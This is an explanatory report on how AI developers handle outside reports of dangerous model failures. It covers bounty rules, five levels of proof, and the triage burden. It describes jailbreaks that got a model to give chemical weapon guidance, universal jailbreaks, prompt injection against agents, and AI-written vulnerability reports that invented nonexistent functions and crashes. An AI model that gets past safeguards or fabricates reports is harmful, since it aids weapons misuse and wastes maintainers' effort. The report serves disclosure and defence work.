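# Proof burdens for people who report dangerous AI model failures

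## Who reports dangerous AI failures and what counts as proof

People outside an AI company sometimes find that one of its models does something dangerous, either unprompted or when they get it to. They have to convince the company that the failure is real before it fixes anything. The proof burden is the evidence a reporter must supply before a developer will accept, investigate or reward a report. Developers set it in their intake policies, which are published rules on what reports they accept, through which channel and with what evidence. Proof is a harder problem for AI than for most products, because the clearest way to prove that a model gives dangerous help is to show the help it gave.

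Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe a typical case in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training program MATS, had got past the protections on a model from xAI (now SpaceXAI). The model's answers included clear, step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. Each form of evidence he could send had a drawback. A bare description is easy to ignore, and the full answers would put weapons instructions into an email inbox. The prompts would let the company run the test itself, but they would let anyone else who read the message do the same. Barton-Cooper sent screenshots, with the chemical weapon evidence redacted, to the address xAI gives for problems with its models, and received only an automated reply. Outsiders cannot tell whether a person at xAI read the report,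 or whether unredacted answers would have changed anything.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Some come from training the model to refuse, and others are separate filters, called classifiers, that check its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many different dangerous requests. Universal jailbreaks can be much harder to find in some models than in others. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites a January 2026 test in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recorded no universal jailbreak after more than 1,700 hours of attack, although testers found narrower ones. Three months later, the UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's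 GPT-5.5 within six hours.

Some failures need no jailbreak, and some have already hurt someone. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "flaw" as any conditions or behavior that allow a breach of a safety or security policy, and an "incident" as a real event that has led to harm, loss or such a breach. Someone who reports an incident can usually point to the damage as proof, but if no one has exploited a flaw yet, the person reporting it has only the model's behavior to show.

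### Reporters and recipients

People who report AI failures start with very different amounts of access and trust. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* sorts evaluators by their independence from the developer. The developer's own staff are first-party, people it contracts are second-party, and people with no contract are third-party. Third parties include ordinary users who come across a bad answer, independent researchers, and most academics. Contracted evaluators know whom to contact, but they have limited influence over what the developer does. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. He reports that developers listen but contest the severity of its findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

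Rival companies can also report failures. According to CNAS, US officials received reports in June 2026 that researchers at Amazon, which also builds AI models, and at several other companies had jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A rival has the skill to find such a failure but may also have a commercial interest in publicizing it, so the recipient has reason to check the evidence carefully.

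That case also shows that the developer is not always the first to hear of a failure. Even when it is, it may have several reporting channels. OpenAI, for example, has one form for harmful content and another, on the platform Bugcrowd, for security flaws. Bugcrowd and its competitor HackerOne host bug bounties, programs that pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Bugcrowd also handles triage for OpenAI, which means it does the first sorting of reports into those worth investigating and those to close. A coordination center takes a report and passes it to every company affected by the flaw. The oldest is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.

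Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems run by developers, coordinators and public databases. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has 7 fields, 4 of them compulsory, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Only three of the twelve systems accept anonymous reports. The researchers also consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations and repeatedly found that reporters wanted simple forms while recipients wanted more detail. Both preferences are reasonable, since recipients have to work out any details that reporters leave out.

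Software security has argued over these matters for decades. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. CERT/CC has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the custom, the finder held off publishing for a few months but could still warn other affected parties in private. Companies later added bounties, many of which now come with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the reporter to share findings. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Governments have also adopted coordinated disclosure. EU law requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process, and in July 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, joined the NSA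 and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK in publishing guidance on how to run one. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* still notes general disagreement about the proper way to disclose. Coordinated disclosure is also harder to apply to AI. CERT/CC's handbook, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, describes a weakness common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, so there was no single vendor to notify.

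### Five levels of proof

Evidence of a failure comes in five grades, which are easier to tell apart with a harmless example. Suppose a developer has instructed its homework helper never to write a whole essay, and a student finds that it will.

| Level of proof | What the developer receives | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Described | An email in which the student says that the helper wrote an essay | Did it happen? (on the student's word) |
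| Shown | A transcript of the chat | Did it happen? (with evidence) |
| Repeatable | The student's exact words, with which the developer's staff get an essay in eight tries out of ten | Will it happen again? |
| General | Results in which the same approach produces essays in history, biology and French, and finished worksheets too | How widely does it happen? |
| Shown to give real help | A comparison in which students with the helper write better essays than students with a library and a search engine | How much does it matter? |

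A written description takes the reporter little effort, and sometimes it is enough. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* advises analysts to presume that a report is credible and then look for reasons to think otherwise, because wasting some work on a bad report is better than turning away a good one. In easy cases, a short description or a screenshot will do, though CERT/CC wants images to support a written account, never to replace it. Chatbot transcripts pose a further difficulty because anyone can edit them. The developer can check a transcript against its own logs if the reporter supplies a session identifier, which is an optional field in FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built.

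The repeatable level requires a working exploit, also called a proof of concept, which is an input or procedure that makes the failure happen again when someone else runs it. Repeatability is a matter of degree for models, because the same model may refuse a request one minute and answer it the next. Longpre and Appel recommend that reports state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. The developer's staff also need to know the model's version and how the reporter reached it, such as through a website or another company's product. Most forms collect only the model's name, so staff who fail to reproduce a result may have tested a different system.

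Sources define a general jailbreak differently. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if it works across many requests, even in unrelated domains. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks measures breadth by the number of distinct attack tasks on which one technique works, so a jailbreak can score as broad without working on biology requests. Other writers use "universal" for a flaw that affects many companies' models, which Longpre and Appel call transferable. Evidence that a jailbreak meets one of these definitions is not evidence that it meets the others. Proving generality is also burdensome, because the reporter has to try many dangerous requests and ends up with many dangerous answers.

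The top level concerns uplift, the help a model gives toward a harmful task beyond what the person could already get elsewhere. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak with no uplift gets the lowest rating, however broad it is. The company illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Assuming no other tool could find it then, a jailbreak that let a model find it would have rated as severe. A jailbreak that let a model do the same today would give no uplift, because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

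A transcript therefore cannot establish uplift by itself. Someone also has to know what other help is available and judge whether the model's answer is correct. A skilled programmer may be able to do both for a software attack. For a chemical weapon, the reporter would need specialist knowledge and could not safely or lawfully check the instructions by following them. A developer can also run an uplift trial, which few outsiders could do. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards, for example, includes preliminary results from a trial that used a recently discovered jailbreak.

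A report doesn't have to meet the levels in order. An answer can be alarming even if nobody can reproduce it, and Anthropic allows for this by letting its graders raise a rating when a jailbreak has produced, for example, a new and critical vulnerability in widespread software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. CERT/CC also separates whether a vulnerability exists from how much it matters. Its sample report form has one field for how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability and another for the impact. A vulnerability can be real even when the reporter is wrong about its consequences, although CERT/CC counts exaggeration against a report's credibility.

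### Proof for reading, fixing and paying

How much of this evidence a reporter needs depends on what the developer is deciding. A developer deciding whether to read a report carefully needs to know only that the report concerns its product and might well be true. CERT/CC puts scope first and sees no need to judge the credibility of a report that would be out of scope even if true. Extra evidence doesn't help the reporter in that case, and several AI developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. The channel matters too. According to TechInformed, the joint guidance of July 2026 warns that suppliers may overlook or undervalue reports that come in through customer support. Barton-Cooper's screenshots may have stalled at this stage, before anyone weighed them as evidence.

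Fixing a failure takes more evidence, since engineers have to see it happen, change something and check that it has stopped. CERT/CC's *Providing Useful Information in a Vulnerability Report* lists what helps, including the exact product version, a proof of concept or instructions for reproducing the problem, and a description of the impact. Reports with too little information may be delayed or rejected. But describing impact takes much less than measuring uplift, and engineers can start work without that measurement. They may not need many examples either. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

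Whoever runs a bounty has to rank findings against one another to decide what to pay, and this is where generality and uplift matter most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade the reports themselves, often by criteria that reporters cannot see, and that a company that advertises how well its models resist attack has a motive to grade low. Reporters then cannot know in advance how much proof will be enough.

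When a developer publishes rules only for its bounty, the standard for being paid in effect becomes the standard for being heard, even for people who want no money. Someone with one alarming transcript and no universal jailbreak could reasonably conclude that the company does not want the report. Developers can separate the decision to accept a report from the decision to pay for it. Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, for example, pays nothing and takes submissions from anyone. CPO Magazine reports that the joint guidance also advises suppliers to state their minimum requirements, including the proof of concept they want.

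### Suspected harms of a high burden

Demanding a lot of proof filters out weak reports, but it may also do damage. One worry is that proving a failure leaves behind hazardous artifacts, such as a working prompt or a harmful answer. These carry an information hazard, the risk that spreading true information could cause harm or help someone cause it. There is demand for such artifacts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. CERT/CC already asks people who publish a software vulnerability on their own to leave out any full proof of concept that others could misuse.

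A high burden of proof may also deter people from reporting. Longpre and Appel write that many researchers never report the flaws they find, but attribute this to a lack of legal protection and infrastructure, so it is still unclear how much proof demands contribute.

Reporters may also face legal risk. Probing a model for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies. A safe harbor, which is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or loss of access, may not clearly cover jailbreaks. For sexual images of children, real or synthetic, possessing or submitting the evidence may itself be a crime. The FLARE-AI form therefore starts with a question about such material, and reporters who answer yes are directed to the proper authorities and cannot submit the report.

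## What AI developers' reporting rules require

All three worries depend on the assumption that developers demand a working exploit, which their published rules only partly support. Anthropic requires one for reports of flaws in its code. The bounties that Anthropic and OpenAI run for universal jailbreaks require more, because one prompt that works on one request isn't enough to win. Many other programs reject jailbreak reports, however strong the proof, and some channels that accept them set no standard of proof.

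The table compares eight reporting channels and gives the date of each channel's terms. "Not stated" means that the developer's policy or announcement does not address the point. The last two rows are based on Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and "not reported" marks terms that they do not give.

| Channel | In scope | Proof | Who may submit | NDA | Pay | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
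| Anthropic, general bounty (May 2026) | Flaws in code and infrastructure, not jailbreaks | Working proof of concept | Anyone not under US sanctions | None mentioned, but no disclosure until Anthropic confirms in writing | Yes | Acknowledgment in three business days |
| Anthropic, email for model problems (May 2026) | Jailbreaks and other safety issues | Enough detail to replicate | Anyone | Not stated | Not stated | None specific to jailbreaks |
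| Anthropic, universal-jailbreak bounty (2025) | Universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics | One technique that works across many topics | Invited applicants | Yes | Up to $25,000 | "Timely feedback", with no deadline |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak channel (June 2026) | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Not stated in the announcements | Anyone | No | None | 24-hour monitoring of "key" channels |
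| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaked company secrets, account abuse | 50% success rate for hijacking, plausible and material harm for other agent actions | Researchers who apply | Not stated | Yes, amounts not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty (July 2026) | Universal biology jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and later models | One prompt that passes a fixed question set | Accepted applicants | Yes | $50,000, less for partial success | Not stated |
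| Google, feedback buttons (August 2026) | Unsafe or unlawful answers | The answer itself, with no place to describe the method | Users | Not reported | Not reported | None |
| SpaceXAI, safety email (August 2026) | Model issues | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

### Flaws in code and failures of models

In the May 7, 2026 version of its general bounty rules on HackerOne, Anthropic says researchers "must validate all vulnerabilities and provide a working proof of concept". It pays nothing for a report without enough detail to reproduce the problem. If several people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only for the first report, and only if it can fully reproduce the problem. Next to the proof requirement, Anthropic warns that it may close false or theoretical reports generated by automated scanners or AI, so the requirement seems largely meant to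 keep out unchecked claims.

Until May 2026, Anthropic also ran a separate disclosure program whose terms included no rewards, and it too required a working proof of concept (Anthropic, 2026). Payment is therefore not the only reason for the requirement, which applied to people reporting flaws in Anthropic's code even if they wanted no money.

The general bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Anthropic asks people who find them to email it "with enough detail for us to replicate the issue". For a jailbreak, that normally means sending the prompts, which together make a working exploit. Reporters may not need to send the model's dangerous answers, since Anthropic's staff could use the prompts to produce those themselves. Anthropic gives only this one-sentence instruction and doesn't explain whether a reporter should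 redact anything, how many examples to send, or whether it will look at a report with too little detail.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), on the company's own website, gives another email address for jailbreaks. For ordinary security flaws, it lists screenshots, screen recordings and proof-of-concept scripts as evidence that a reporter should be ready to provide. Someone who reads only that page could reasonably think that a screenshot is enough.

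Both policies also bar researchers from exploiting a flaw "beyond what is minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists. This limit can be simple to follow for a flaw in code. A researcher who finds a way into other people's accounts, for example, can demonstrate it on a second account of their own and stop there. The minimum is unclear for a jailbreak, because one dangerous answer might be luck and neither policy specifies how many are enough.

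OpenAI draws the line between code and models differently. In March 2026, it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose real risks but don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The two bounty teams can pass reports to each other, so a reporter who picks the wrong program doesn't have to start again. The new program partly reversed OpenAI's position, since it had argued that model safety issues are a poor fit for bounties because they are not separate flaws that it can fix directly.

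The new program sets a numerical standard of proof only for third-party prompt injection, an attack in which text planted by an outsider takes control of someone else's AI agent (a model that can act on that person's behalf). The attack must succeed at least 50% of the time, which is more lenient than requiring an exploit that always works. An attack that leaks a user's private data in four out of ten tries would still fall short. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many tries a reporter should make.

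For other harmful actions by an agent, OpenAI sets no reproduction rate, but the report must "indicate plausible and material harm". A report that an agent did something destructive once, with no attacker involved, therefore has a better chance of being accepted than the 50% figure suggests.

General jailbreaks remain out of scope, but OpenAI may consider a flaw case by case if it opens a direct path to user harm and has a discrete fix. An outsider can often show the path to harm, but may not be able to tell whether a discrete fix exists without seeing how the safeguards work. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information that a search engine easily finds. The search-engine exclusion is a rough test of uplift, so OpenAI can reject a jailbreak that works every time if it has too little impact.

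### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Both companies do pay for jailbreaks, through programs that researchers must apply to join. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 in 2024 for new universal jailbreaks, defined as those that get the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. In a round with the same top reward, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and required them to get the model to answer all ten in detail. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task over two months.

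In May 2025, Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 and gave participants access to classifiers it had not yet released (Anthropic, 2025). When that round ended later in the month, Anthropic moved the participants to a new program that tested Claude Opus 4. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that both companies were still running invitation-only bounties in August 2026.

OpenAI has changed its version more often. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required one prompt that would get answers to ten biological and chemical questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut this to five biology questions, and the prompt had to work from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose prompt got answers to all five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation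 and experience, and OpenAI decides whom to admit.

These programs demand proof of generality, the fourth of the five levels. Someone who gets detailed answers to four of the five questions has found something serious but has not met the standard, though OpenAI may grant a smaller award. The programs use "universal" in a limited sense. A prompt that gets answers to five biology questions may not work for cyberattacks, so it might not count as universal by the definition CNAS uses. Because the questions are fixed in advance, participants know when they have proved enough and don't have to invent dangerous requests of their own.

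The high bar makes sense for contests that test safeguards, but it is harder to justify if those contests are the only way to report a biological jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that they are, and that anyone whom a developer rejects, or who refuses the NDA, has no safe way to report. Anthropic's rules are slightly more open. Besides providing an email address, it announced in May 2025 that it would take reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on social media and other public platforms. The form for these reports, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, covers any that the reporter has identified. But the jailbreaks must still be universal, and neither route comes with guidance on sending dangerous material. So Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that there is no demonstrably safe route, even though an address exists.

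People who join give up the right to talk about what they find. OpenAI's NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and communications with the company. Anthropic's NDA, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it, covers jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it expressly consents to disclosure. They add that participants can't be sure whether they may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. In its general bounty, however, Anthropic promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws to other organizations.

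Flaws in code can also pay much more. Exceptional critical findings in OpenAI's bug bounty can now earn more than three times the Bio Bounty's reward, Pogorelec reported in November 2026 in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Researchers who dislike the developers' terms have other options, such as the public contest that the security company Gray Swan relaunched in October 2026. It offers $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

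### Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks

The clearest exception to these rules is the HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced on June 30, as the company prepared to restore access to the model. Submitters do not sign an NDA, may report the same jailbreak to other developers, and may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

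Neither that announcement nor the longer post that followed it sets a minimum standard of evidence. In the later post, Anthropic invites researchers to submit "potential" cyber jailbreaks, which suggests that a finding need not be certain. Anthropic also explains the draft severity scale there, so a reporter can work out which evidence would raise a rating, but not what Anthropic needs before it will investigate. A reporter with a transcript but no reliable prompt could submit the transcript without breaking any rule in the announcements, but would have no assurance that anyone would pursue it.

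Anthropic's promises about its response are similarly partial. It said it was creating a team to watch key jailbreak channels around the clock, but it didn't name the channels. It promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, as soon as it had confirmed their severity. Someone still has to supply or gather the evidence needed to confirm it.

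Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask why a company would run an open channel for reports about cyberattacks and a closed one for reports about biological and chemical weapons. They suspect that outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does, since Anthropic opened the cyber channel after the US government had forced it to restrict the model. The timing supports them, but a company could also have good reasons to keep tighter control of biological findings, which are harder to check and which nobody can patch once they have spread. The cyber channel pays nothing, although Anthropic itself has written, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note, that a lack of well-paid legitimate channels could tempt a malicious researcher to sell a jailbreak.

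### Reports that no proof will rescue

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) gives the broadest evidence on which companies accept which kinds of report. The three University of Edinburgh researchers took 264 companies, from developers of large models to makers of apps and data-science tools, from lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for reporting policies on bounty platforms, in the files where websites list their security contacts, and through search engines, then checked each company's own site.

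A review of AI companies found 168 policies or contact pages. Thirty-six percent of the companies had no reporting channel, 40% ran a bounty program, and 16% had a disclosure program that paid nothing. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws. These figures describe the whole industry better than its largest developers. Among companies that provide models, 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI flaws.

Piao and colleagues then read the AI rules of the 48 companies that had any. They split the text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of the researchers sorted the same 100 passages separately and agreed closely. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of those accepted reports of them. Harmful or insecure output was accepted more often, with ten acceptances and twelve exclusions. Companies accepted 91% of the flaws that their policies defined as breaking a familiar security rule,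 for instance by exposing another customer's data.

Companies' reasons for excluding AI flaws matter most for the proof burden. Eight companies wanted a demonstrable impact, and five objected that people could not reproduce the problem. Better evidence could answer either objection. But seven companies regarded the behavior as expected, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch the flaw. Even a flawless working exploit would only show those seven companies behavior they already expect.

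Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, are that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing it may be infeasible. A reporter could dispute the first reason for a weapons jailbreak, since the people at risk are not in the chat, but repeating the jailbreak a hundred times wouldn't help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two routes Google offers. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which brings no acknowledgment. The other is a form for unlawful content, where Google warns that it may take no action. Users can flag a bad answer through either route but have nowhere to explain how a jailbreak works, so they cannot easily give Google's engineers the evidence the engineers would need.

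A working exploit can also get a report accepted by a program that would otherwise refuse it. Piao and colleagues identified nine companies that actively encouraged AI reports, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Even these companies excluded some flaws, but five made exceptions for demonstrable harm and four for reproducible problems or a strong proof of concept. The travel company Priceline, for example, reviews AI flaws case by case and pays for those that someone can exploit "in a meaningful way". In such programs, more proof improves a reporter's chances but doesn't guarantee that the company will accept the report.

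Microsoft publishes a separate table of severity ratings for AI flaws, and Piao and colleagues counted more AI-related changes to its policy than to any other company's, mostly to how it sets rewards. Under one of Microsoft's definitions, an adversarial perturbation must produce a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". Read literally, this excludes inputs that cause the same failure only some of the time. Meta also lists inconsistent reproduction as a reason for excluding AI flaws.

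The Future of Life Institute, an independent nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, compared seven developers' bounties in July 2025. Google accepted reports of several kinds of attack on its models, including model theft and training data extraction, but not jailbreaks. Meta restricted its bounty to privacy and security problems. The institute found no bounty at xAI or at two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave confirm that in August 2026, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they had.

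The comparison goes out of date quickly. For OpenAI, it listed only one-off early access for safety researchers, with no announced payment, but OpenAI opened its first agent bounty for biology the same month. DeepSeek and Zhipu may also have changed their rules since then. The institute's Summer 2026 index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. Those grades cover much more than reporting, so they are weak evidence of how any of the five companies treats an outsider's proof.

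To estimate the effect of excluding harmful content from reporting programs, Piao and colleagues linked the companies in their sample to 320 incidents from a public database of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The 41% figure is rough because the database depends on what journalists and volunteers choose to submit. It still suggests that many of the failures the public hears about would have fallen outside the companies' reporting programs.

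### Silent policies

The largest group in the study, 115 companies, had a policy or contact address that didn't mention AI. They included Huawei, Samsung, Intel and Zoom. Forty-nine of the 115 host their policies on platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which have added categories for AI flaws to their forms. A reporter can therefore select "prompt injection" from a menu without knowing whether the company accepts such reports.

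A company may accept reports of AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. The policy of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, didn't, but the company had fixed several, including one that let an attacker run code through its agent. Piao and colleagues could judge only what companies had written, and a company may be more or less generous in practice. Reporters still have to gather evidence before they know whether anyone wants it.

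Rules on response times are inconsistent too. Sixty-five percent of the policies that mentioned AI included a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of those that didn't. Some companies committed to 90 days, and others only to replying as soon as possible. The study covers policies up to August 2025, and companies were changing them quickly. At least twenty changed their AI rules in 2024, and more than fifteen did so in the first eight months of 2025.

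SpaceXAI excludes model issues from its bug bounty but directs people who find them to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper sent screenshots there and received only an automated reply.

### Developers as reporters

The rules developers set for their own reports of flaws in other companies' products make a useful comparison. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that its staff and AI agents find in outside software. Its reports typically describe the impact and the affected versions, and include reproduction steps or a proof of concept "where possible", so OpenAI treats a working exploit as normal but not essential. A security engineer reviews each report before it goes out. OpenAI prefers to write directly to a vendor's security team and generally won't take part in bug bounties.

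OpenAI may also publish a flaw without the vendor's consent if the vendor doesn't respond or seems unlikely to act. When Anthropic reports a flaw and hears nothing for 15 days, it aims to refer the matter to an outside coordinator, and to publish once its deadline has passed. People who report flaws to these companies have much less leverage. Participants in OpenAI's Bio Bounty are bound by the NDA, and those who use Anthropic's general bounty agree to wait for written confirmation from the company, which sets no deadline for giving it.

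The comparison isn't exact, since the outbound rules concern software and the strictest inbound rules concern biology. A developer could fairly argue that a published biology jailbreak might work on other companies' models long after the developer had fixed its own. That would justify keeping the prompt secret, but it is a weaker reason to stop a researcher from disclosing that a problem existed and that the developer took months to fix it.

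### One transcript, several developers

Someone with one alarming transcript and no prompt that works reliably has very different options depending on the developer. Suppose a chatbot has given this person detailed help with a biological weapon. If the chatbot is Anthropic's, they can email the company but can't supply enough detail to replicate the answer. If it is OpenAI's, they have too little evidence for the Bio Bounty, and the Safety Bug Bounty would accept the report only as an exception, so they are left with the ordinary form for reporting harmful content. Google's users can press a button to report the answer, and SpaceXAI's users can write to an address that has no stated standard for reports.

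If the same person spent a month turning the transcript into a jailbreak that worked every time on many biology questions, Anthropic's staff could replicate it. OpenAI might pay $50,000 for it if the company admitted the person to its program and the prompt passed the program's questions. The jailbreak would still be outside the scope of Google's and Meta's disclosure programs. Nobody outside SpaceXAI can tell whether the extra work would make any difference there.

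## Why developers ask for a working exploit

Someone has to spend a month turning one alarming transcript into a jailbreak that works every time, and developers have good reasons to leave that work to the reporter. Most security reports turn out to be invalid, and checking one takes much longer than writing one. A working exploit also makes the flaw easier to fix.

### The cost of false reports

The best-known project affected by false reports is curl, a free program for transferring data that has many billions of installations. While curl still paid bounties, its creator, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each. One report could take up to twelve hours of skilled work. Some reports were entirely made up, such as an AI-written example in Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026)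 that named a function that doesn't exist and described a crash that never happened.

Stenberg tried milder remedies first, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning reporters didn't work well because they could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. In early 2026, curl received 20 submissions, none of which contained a real vulnerability, and the project ended its bounty on February 1.

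Bounty platforms had similar trouble. In March 2026, Bugcrowd's queue grew by 334% in three weeks, almost entirely because of poor submissions. Bugcrowd traced these to novices with AI tools, automated pipelines, and security firms that appeared to be submitting junk to train their own AI systems on Bugcrowd's verdicts. Bugcrowd's *sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* makes the strongest case for requiring proof. Writing a convincing report used to be hard, because the writer had to understand the code, reproduce the problem and build a proof of concept. AI has made such reports easy to write, but checking them takes as much work as before, so Bugcrowd argues that people shouldn't spend any time on a report without a reproducible proof of concept.

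HackerOne received 46,947 submissions that same month, 76% more than a year earlier, according to *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026). About 25% were valid, a share that had held steady as the volume grew. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that volume was 130% above the previous year's by the third quarter. Both platforms sell triage, so they have an interest in describing it as difficult, but companies that receive the reports describe the same pressure. The software company Elastic got more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer there spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, according to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*. GitHub, which hosts software projects, now asks for a working proof of concept that demonstrates a security impact. GitHub's *Raising the bar* attributes this to a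 sharp increase in reports that show none.

False reports were common before chatbots. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) cites HackerOne's figure that 54% of submissions were invalid before the platform began to tackle the problem in 2015. HackerOne said it cut this to around 25% by letting companies limit how often people could report and turn away those with poor records. Requiring proof is therefore not the only way to reduce false reports.

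None of these figures covers jailbreaks, which take different work to check. If a report includes the prompt, a developer's staff can run it in minutes and find out whether the transcript is genuine. But they may then need a chemist or a biologist to judge whether the answer is dangerous, and having the prompt doesn't make that judgment any easier.

### Exploits written by AI

Since the spring of 2026, false reports have become a weaker reason to ask for a working exploit, at least for software. curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without a bounty, and by April it was confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, a slightly higher rate than before AI tools became common, as Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Removing the bounty may have helped, but AI tools were also improving, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. By October, false AI reports had almost disappeared,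 although every recent report had involved AI to some extent. The maintainers were still overloaded, but now by reports of real problems.

Building a proof of concept was once among the hardest parts of a reporter's work, but now it takes "just a prompt or two", according to Stenberg (2026) in *ignore the slop*. Requiring a proof of concept filters reports partly by making them laborious to produce, so the requirement may remove fewer weak reports as that labor disappears.

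A working exploit also doesn't prove that a flaw is a security problem. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that uses AI to search free software for flaws, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Each came with a working proof of concept, which Anthropic also requires from outsiders who report flaws in its own code. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl's maintainers confirmed five (11%) as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Similarly, a jailbreak can work reliably but give no uplift.

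### What engineers need for a repair

Repair gives developers a stronger reason to ask for proof. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl's team handles a report that seems to have merit. The team questions the reporter, runs any code included in the report, and works out what triggers the flaw and what it could lead to. Team members then agree on a severity with the reporter and draft a first patch, which also tests whether they have understood the problem. Once they have confirmed a flaw, they can usually fix it quickly.

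Running the exploit also protects staff from being swayed by a report's wording. Elastic calls such influence the largest source of wrong decisions, for people and AI alike, because a report that describes a finding as critical primes whoever reads it. Elastic confirms about half of the findings it tries to reproduce. The others often fail because the reporter tested an old version or the software was behaving as intended.

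Engineers can respond to a jailbreak by training the model further or adjusting a filter, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. They then have to check that the jailbreak no longer works and that harmless requests still get answers. Without the reporter's prompt, they can't tell whether their change stopped the jailbreak.

But developers may need only one prompt. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) from Anthropic, New York University and MATS tested how well a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They used six known types of jailbreak and three models, the largest being OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each type, they had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of a successful example, aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained a filter on the imitations and on harmless requests.

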